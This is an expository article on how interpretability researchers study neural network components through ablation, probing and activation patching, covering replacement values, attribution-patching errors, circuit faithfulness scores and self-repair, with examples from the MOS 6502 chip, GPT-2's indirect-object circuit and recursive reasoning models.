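# Ablation and probing: how researchers find out what an unexplained neural network component does, and where the methods fail

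## What it means to find out what a component does

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the program's layout and the training procedure that adjusts the weights. They do not choose what each part of the finished network will do, and often nobody knows. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and much of their work consists of studying one part, or component, at a time to learn what it does.

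Researchers approach the question in three main ways. In ablation, they replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. In probing, they train a small decoder, called a probe, to predict some property of the input or the task from the component's activity. For very small networks, they also try to prove from the weights that a proposed account of the component explains how well the network performs. Neuroscientists have long used methods similar to ablation and probing, studying injured brains and recording from healthy ones. Researchers have tested the neuroscientific methods on a machine that engineers already understood completely, which is rarely possible with trained networks.

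### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from the era of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and their wiring accurately enough for a simulated copy to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

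Then they damaged the animal. For each transistor in turn they forced its input high, so that it stayed switched on, and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the fault made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

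If we reasoned as neurologists do about brain injuries, we would call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". A processor runs any program by fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out, so all three games run on the same circuits and differ only in their instructions. A given transistor might belong to a full adder, a small circuit that adds binary digits, and it does the same job there whatever program is running. If a fault in that transistor stops only Donkey Kong, presumably only that game, before displaying its first frame, uses the adder in a way that the fault disrupts. A fourth game should run without a true Donkey Kong transistor, but whether it runs without part of an adder depends on the additions it performs.

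The experiment was crude in some respects. Drawing a first frame is a coarse measure of behaviour, and a transistor stuck in the "on" position is not the same as a missing one (what replaces a removed part also matters a great deal in neural networks). Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the damage if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. The result is therefore an argument against inferring a part's job directly from what fails without it, but not against intervening.

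Working with larger parts helps only somewhat. In a thought experiment from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with no picture all have damage to the video card. This finding correctly identifies the module but doesn't explain how a video card makes a picture.

Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative than disabling them. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors showed strong "tuning" to brightness, like the tuning neuroscientists report for cells in the visual system. Yet none of the five they display is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because both quantities differ between stages of the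 game. A further analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the processor, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This component does X" can mean at least three things, and the chip supplies a case of each.

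| Claim | On the chip | Method that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The component carries certain information | The transistor's switching rate varies with pixel brightness | Probing |
| The behaviour needs the component | Donkey Kong fails to start when the transistor is stuck on | Ablation |
| The component computes a stated function | The transistor is part of a circuit that adds binary digits | Proof, or experiments on predictions that only this function makes |

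Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate information that a system merely represents from information that its later stages use, and showing that a part matters from showing what role it plays.

Probing tests whether information can be read from a network's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes, the most common kind, as essentially equivalent to a standard technique for decoding brain scans. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activity of one layer, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because something further upstream may drive both the layer's activity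 and the refusal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that, in a network that counts objects in images, a probe could read the count from some activity that had no effect on the answer, but could read little from other activity that did affect it.

Ablation comes closer to showing whether a network uses a component, because the researcher changes something and observes the effect. The conclusion holds only for the inputs tested and the particular change made, and it depends on how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues cite the zebra finch, where briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit that soon passes. The two experiments support different conclusions about whether the bird needs that region to sing, and neither shows what the region computes.

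A claim about function is more demanding, because it covers the component's output for every input, including untested ones. Observing the whole network's behaviour cannot settle such a claim, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways, as *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out. A researcher can address the claim directly with a proof, by writing down the proposed function, showing from the weights that the component computes it exactly or within a known error, and deriving how well a network with such a component must perform. Where a proof isn't feasible, experiments can still help if the proposed function predicts something that its rivals do not, such as which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

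Textbooks explain all this for the 6502. Transistors make up logic gates with known truth tables, gates make up adders, and adders make up the arithmetic unit. No such textbook exists for a trained network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers normally validate methods on data where the right answer is known, and that trained weights do not supply one. It also warns that researchers who test their tools only on simple, hand-picked cases may end up with tools that find only the simple mechanisms they already expected.

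### The parts of a neural network

The smallest part of a network, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and its own activations form a vector, a list of numbers. A component can be a neuron, a layer, a direction in the space of these vectors, or anything else a researcher chooses to study.

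Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

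Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give other tokens, takes a weighted mixture of information from them and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small stack of ordinary neurons that processes each token's vector separately.

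Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. This makes a network easier to take apart, but it also means that a probe on the stream reveals little about any one component. If a probe at layer 20 can recover the answer to an arithmetic problem, one or more earlier components put it there. The probe doesn't show which ones did, or whether anything after layer 20 uses the answer.

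Even a component that passes both kinds of test may not do what the results suggest. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads that handle clock arithmetic in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, roughly a factor of 6.5 in probability, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Probes on the heads that Quirke selected in this model usually identified the kind of problem in the prompt. The behaviour therefore depended on the heads, and the heads carried information about the task, but these results don't establish that the heads determine which operation the rest of the network performs.

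Quirke tested that conclusion by copying the heads' activity from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. If the activity encodes "add", the copy should make the network favour the sum. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209, but the copied activity produced a larger rise, 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The heads were carrying over the general context of the prompt, with no sign of a separable instruction to add. Other heads, which Quirke did not test, might still encode one.

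### Why recurrent parts are hard to read

A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With $x(t)$ for the input at step $t$ and $h(t)$ for the hidden state,

$$h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)),$$

where $f$, and therefore every weight inside it, is the same at every step. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026 as test cases for interpretability, contains about the plainest version possible:

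$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{ih}x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The matrix $W_{ih}$ brings in the new number and $W_{hh}$ mixes it with the old state. After the last input, a third matrix turns the final state into one score per position, and training pushes the network to give the highest score to the position of the second-largest number. The smallest such network ARC discusses has two hidden neurons, two inputs and 10 weights, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Anyone can measure that error rate by running the network, but ARC wants to know why it is so low, which is a question about function.

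The effect of a weight in $W_{hh}$ depends on the network's current state. For example, a made-up network might have one neuron that starts at zero and follows the rule $h(t+1) = \max(0,\, x(t) - h(t))$. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1, the state goes 1, 0, 1, 0, so the neuron looks like a switch that flips at every step. If the inputs are 1 and then 3, the state ends at 2, the amount by which the input rose. The only recurrent weight is always −1, but an input of 1 produces an output of 1 when the state is 0 and an output of 0 when the state is 2. In a network of sixteen neurons, each neuron's response can depend on the histories of all the others.

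Ablation becomes harder to interpret for the same reason. In the made-up network, silencing the neuron makes its output a constant zero. Cutting only its connection to itself makes it output 1, 1, 1, 1 on a steady input of ones, so anything downstream gets a signal at every step instead of every other step. The smaller cut might well do more harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found something similar in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They damaged a small network that scored 337 on average at Space Invaders, against 148 for random moves. The single connection that mattered most was a loop from one neuron back to itself. Yet removing that whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost no harm. A researcher who had ablated only whole neurons would have dismissed it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged its effect over many combinations of damage,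 they found that it was the most influential neuron in the network.

A change to the hidden state at step 3 passes into every later state, and may not affect behaviour until step 30. The researcher has to choose between ablating a component at one step and ablating it at every step, and the two experiments measure different effects. Probing can find too much, because the hidden state carries everything the network retains from earlier inputs. Some of what a probe finds may be in current use, some stored for a later step, and some left over.

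Barez and colleagues describe two early ways of coping with this. In 1991 Elman reduced the hidden states of a small recurrent network to a few dimensions and followed the path they took as the network processed a sentence word by word. His approach tries to explain how the whole state moves, an option that Hu and colleagues also raise for recurrent computation. In the mid-2010s Karpathy, Li and their colleagues examined individual neurons by hand and found some whose activations tracked quotation marks, open brackets or the length of the current line. A neuron that tracks brackets carries information about them, but researchers have to intervene on the neuron to find out whether the network uses it to close them.

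## How an ablation is carried out, and what to put in place of the removed part

Ablation is the most common way to find out whether a network uses a component. It is easy to do, but the result can be hard to interpret, because the change in the network's behaviour comes partly from losing the component's information and partly from whatever the researcher put in its place.

### One ablation, step by step

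Suppose we want to know whether one attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, helps to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is one of the tasks researchers have studied most. The ablation goes as follows.

1. Choose the component. Here it is the output of one head. It could also be a neuron, a whole layer, or the connection between two parts, in which case only the part at the receiving end gets the changed value.
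2. Choose the inputs, for example a few hundred sentences with the same pattern and different names.
3. Choose the replacement value.
4. Choose a measure. A common one for this task is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores (logits) that the network gives to the right name and to the wrong one.
5. Run the network normally on every sentence and record the measure.
6. Run it again on the same sentences. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output and let all the later layers compute from the new value.
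7. Average the difference between the two runs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the result the ablation loss gap. Write $M(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ for its output with the activation of component $A$ held at $a$. Then

$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the chosen set of inputs and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

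This formula compares the damaged network with the intact one. A researcher can instead compare both with the correct answers, which can give a different result. If a component makes the network worse at the task, removing it improves the score against the correct answers, so the gap becomes negative. The gap can never be negative when it is measured against the intact network's own predictions, so it measures the component's influence but doesn't show whether that influence was good or bad.

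### Four replacement values

Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0. Zero is not necessarily a neutral value, because the later layers adapted during training to the component's usual output, which may be far from zero.

Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over the dataset. If every input is an IOI sentence, the average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name it should be. In general, mean ablation removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

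Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, picked at random. The component really does produce this value, but on a different sentence.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment used to train the network.

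A made-up network shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Let its output be $y = A + B + C^2$. Component $A$ outputs 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half. $B$ and $C$ each output −3 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in $y$ after ablating each component.

| Replacement | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9 | 81 |
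| Mean | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Resample | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks $A$ far above $B$, but mean ablation reverses the order. Most of $A$'s output is a constant 10, which carries no information about the input, and the damage measured by zero ablation includes the loss of that constant. Mean ablation overstates the importance of $C$. The average of −3 and 3 is 0, a value that $C$ never outputs, so mean ablation lowers $C^2$ from 9 to 0 on every input. But only the sign of $C$ varies, and squaring removes the sign, so the network uses no information about the input from $C$. Replacing $C$ with the best constant, either 3 or −3, does no damage. The mean is the best constant for $A$ and $B$ because their later processing is linear and the loss is a squared difference. Real networks usually meet neither condition.

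### Why the learned constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Adding random noise to an activation does not, because some of the original information remains.

Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the replacement is the constant $a$. A total ablation may draw its replacement at random, but since the draw has nothing to do with the input, its loss is just an average of $g(a)$ over the values drawn. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value that goes into it, so

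$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

Every total ablation removes all the information the component conveyed about the input, so if one does more damage than replacing the component with the best constant, missing information cannot explain the extra damage. Li and Janson attribute it to "spoofing", where the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by conflicting with the information from other components.

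They illustrate the difference with a network that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the network should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If a researcher inserts the activation from the other input, the network assigns the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

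Li and Janson measured the gap for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. They included counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. They consider it the best of the earlier methods when such sentences exist.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
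| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the argument is right, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero-ablating the median component. For counterfactual ablation, the median share is close to 100%, but the average gap is still eight times the optimal one, presumably because a few components have very large effects.

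Even with optimal ablation, sometimes every constant distorts the later layers' computation a little, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ can overstate the value of the missing information. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best constant. Training the network with dropout, which switches off random components, can make zero a neutral replacement. But this produces a different network, and Li and Janson expect it to spread each function over more components. Researchers can scale an activation down in stages to see how an effect builds up. To test an explanation in the worst case, they can look for the most harmful replacement instead of the least harmful one.

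### Patching between two inputs

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. For IOI, the clean input might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted input the same sentence with three different names, so that no name is the right answer. Because only the names differ, any effect of swapping an activation should come from them.

Researchers can patch in either direction. In noising, they run the network on the clean input and insert the component's activation from the corrupted one. This tests whether the component is necessary, which it is if the network no longer favors the right answer. In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted input and insert the component's clean activation. This tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer, given that the rest of the network works normally.

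Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. If either of two heads can supply the name alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising one restores the answer. A researcher who only uses noising therefore can't tell a head with a duplicate from an irrelevant one. If the network needs both heads, noising either one destroys the answer, but denoising just one doesn't restore it, so a researcher who only uses denoising can't tell that head from an irrelevant one either.

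The method of corruption matters for denoising too. Causal tracing, a well-known procedure, gives a model a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, hides the words "Eiffel Tower" by adding noise to their vectors, and then checks which restored activations bring back "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson found that restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. When they hid the subject with a learned constant instead of noise, the maximum rose to 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The measured effect was therefore much more concentrated in a few layers when the corruption was less disruptive.

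Researchers often defend patching by arguing that each component only takes values it would really produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites this argument from several earlier studies. Li and Janson answer that the combination of values may still be one the network never produces, since the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one of them. A patch can even activate a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

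### A gradient shortcut and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, and newer models have many more. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measure changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every component at once. If $m$ is the measure, $a$ the current activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make, then

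$$\text{true effect} = m(a+\delta) - m(a), \qquad \text{estimate} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the measure changes at the same rate from $a$ to $a+\delta$. This assumption can fail badly, as it does for component $C$ in the made-up network. Patching $C$ from −3 to 3 leaves $y$ unchanged, because $C^2$ is 9 in both cases. But the gradient of $C^2$ at −3 is −6, and the patch changes $C$ by 6, so the estimated effect is −36.

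Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the source of such errors. By a standard expansion, the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure with respect to the activation. It describes how the gradient itself changes. For $C$ the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 6^2 = 36$, which cancels the mistake exactly. The curve in that example comes from the squaring after $C$, not from $C$ itself, and Zhang and Wang found the same thing in real models. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they tried to correct the estimates with the neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction.

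A researcher can compute the leading error term with one extra backward pass, without running the patch. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score of about 1, as for $C$, means the error may be as large as the estimate. In one 410-million-parameter model, flagging estimates that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is better for choosing which components to patch exactly than for rejecting results.

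The correction helped on most tasks, but by varying amounts. On the five most important components for IOI in GPT-2, it reduced the average error from 18% of the range of true effects to 12%, and to 3% when Zhang and Wang split the patch into five smaller steps. For recall of facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. On IOI in the 410-million-parameter model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. These errors can change which parts a researcher investigates. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

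### How a circuit's score depends on the ablation

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small that kept 87% of the network's logit difference under this test. They mean-ablated whole components, and left each circuit component intact only at the word positions where they thought it contributed to the task.

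Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ignoring word positions. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, which ablated connections at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence, how many sentences went into the mean, and whether the researcher averaged before or after computing percentages.

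The scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can match the network on average without matching it on any single prompt.

Miller and colleagues then examined a small transformer whose parts have known functions, because its weights were compiled directly from a short program. At each position in a string, it reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every string. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had tested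 three circuit-finding algorithms that use resampling, but it scored them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and they fell short. When scored against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

Neither circuit is wrong, because the two ablations test for different things. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything involved in producing the right name, including whatever makes the network output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences tests only for what determines the choice between names. Published circuits may therefore disagree partly because researchers studied slightly different tasks. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

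Li and Janson's comparisons support the same conclusion. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found smaller IOI circuits with a loss gap 84 to 85% below that of the circuit Wang and colleagues made by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made one by only 29%. By this measure, Wang and colleagues had already found most of the components that matter for the task.

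Mueller and colleagues deal with the problem in MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by fixing the choices in advance. Every input comes with set counterfactual inputs, so everyone who submits a circuit faces the same patches. The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the network. MIB computes $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and adds up how far the curve lies from 1. A second score, the area under the curve, rewards circuits for including only parts that help.

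A fixed test makes the submissions comparable, but it favours methods that share its assumptions. For GPT-2 on IOI, attribution patching found circuits with a total distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.03 with counterfactual inputs, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual inputs. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit and scored each method on how well it separated the real connections from the rest, with 1 as perfect. Counterfactual ablation scored lowest on this network, at 0.73, against 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal ablation. These differences are small, but they don't support counterfactual ablation as the best choice in general.

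Exact patching did not always give better circuits than the gradient shortcut. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, exact patching of one connection at a time gave circuits with a distance of 0.49, worse than the shortcut's 0.15. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. It also measures each connection's effect with all the others intact, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing thousands of them together.

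### Ablation by retraining

Engineers also use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they leave a part out of a network's design, train a new network from scratch and compare its score with the original's. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a useful example because researchers have done both kinds of experiment on it.

HRM is a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published in June 2025. It solves Sudokus, mazes and the coloured-grid puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI. It has two modules, each with its own state. A fast module updates the low-level state $z_L$ several times, and then a slow module updates the high-level state $z_H$ once:

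$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L).$$

After a few such cycles, the network produces an answer from $z_H$. An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each pass from the previous pass's final states, and training corrects the answer after every pass. Sapient compared the two speeds to slow and fast processing in the brain and presented this hierarchy as the key to the model's success.

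ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested that explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in place of the two modules, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing two passes in training instead of one added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

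*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. TRM solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, against 55.0% for HRM, with less than a fifth of HRM's parameters. Going back to two separate networks lowered TRM's score to 82.4%. Going back to HRM's training shortcut, which computes gradients through only the last two updates, lowered it to 56.5%. Splitting the state into more parts also gave a lower score, which *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports as 77.6%.

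Small differences between retrained networks may be due to chance in training. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, repeated TRM's training almost exactly, and the resulting network scored 10% on the harder version of ARC-AGI, compared with 7.8% for the original. McGovern attributes the difference to randomness in training, though the repeat also used four inner cycles instead of six.

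Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, also found that a recurrent transformer with a single state could match HRM on Sudoku and even solve slightly more puzzles. But the trained HRM still depended on its high-level state, $z_H$. When they set $z_H$ to zero at every pass, the share of correct Sudoku cells fell by 19.3 points, and the share of valid maze paths fell by 32.5 points. Retraining without a part tests whether some network can learn the task without it, while removing the part from a trained network tests whether that network now depends on it. The results can differ because training can distribute the work differently when the part is missing from the start, but a trained network has no chance to reorganise.

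The two experiments can also disagree in the opposite direction. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and another with a single pass, then tested both with a single pass. The model trained with up to 16 scored more than 15 points higher. Giving it more passes at test time made less difference. The outer loop mattered mainly because it improved the weights during training, so only cutting passes from the finished model would have underestimated its importance.

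The choice of replacement value also matters in the maze-solving HRM. Zeroing $z_L$ at any single pass lowered performance by at most 4.5 points. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the $z_L$ from a different maze, from the fifth pass onward, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points. The same swap for $z_H$ had almost no effect until the last pass. So zeroing suggests that $z_H$ matters more, while patching from another maze suggests that $z_L$ carries the path for most of the computation. The patching result probably includes a good deal of spoofing, but the spoofing is informative here because a swapped state can give the network the wrong path only if the network reads the path from that state.

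TRM's handling of ARC-AGI puzzles is an extreme example of dependence. When the model answers a puzzle, it receives the test grid and an identifying code, but not the worked examples. It learned the code's meaning from those examples during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy drops to zero if the code is blank or random. HRM uses the same kind of code. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that earlier versions without it, which saw the worked examples directly, had done well on larger sets of similar puzzles.

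## Backup components and self-repair after ablation

After an ablation, a network may still perform a task without any retraining, because another component already does the same job or because later components change their outputs in response. Either effect can make an important component look unimportant.

### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a network's output is $y = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two components and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces $y$ to 0. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will score both as useless, and will lose the whole output if they then remove both.

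Ablating both components lowers $y$ by 1, but ablating either one alone doesn't change it. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of redundancy. Another option is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. We add the components one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one changes $y$. Component $a$ raises $y$ from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if $b$ is already there, so its Shapley value is ½. The value of $b$ is also ½, and the two values add up to the full output of 1.

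| Network | Cost of removing $a$ | Cost of removing $b$ | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In the second network the output needs both components, not just either one, but the Shapley values are the same. They divide the credit sensibly but don't show whether the components can replace each other or must work together. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every subset of components. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher can test, but about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. In practice researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with their Space Invaders network.

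In this example, $b$ outputs 1 whether or not $a$ is present. In self-repair, by contrast, a later component changes its output after the ablation. Suppose $y = a + c$, where $c$ is 0 when $a$ is 1, and 1 when $a$ is 0. Here too, removing $a$ leaves $y$ at 1, but only because $c$ changes from 0 to 1.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on IOI sentences such as the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the model's behavior on this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.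 Two "negative name movers" lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

To check whether the three name movers were the only heads copying the name, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other late heads were now supplying the name. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of these eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the repeated name.

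A circuit that leaves out the backups can still reproduce the intact network's behaviour, so Wang and colleagues added a stricter test, called completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is working, and $M$ the whole network. For every set of components $K$ within the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that the circuit and the network respond alike to the same damage. In the $\max$ example, a circuit containing only $a$ passes the ordinary test perfectly. But if we remove $a$ from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs 1.

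A simpler IOI circuit, without the backups and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference of 3.56, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit was better by this ordinary test, but it proved incomplete when researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the network. The full circuit stayed close to the network under those removals, but failed a harder test in which a search procedure looked for the removals that produced the largest gap between the two. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even the full circuit's 26 heads left much of the network's response to damage unexplained.

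Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from training with dropout, which rewards networks that can work without any one part.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

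McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the layer's own addition to the residual stream raises the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also removes anything that later layers would have built from the missing output.

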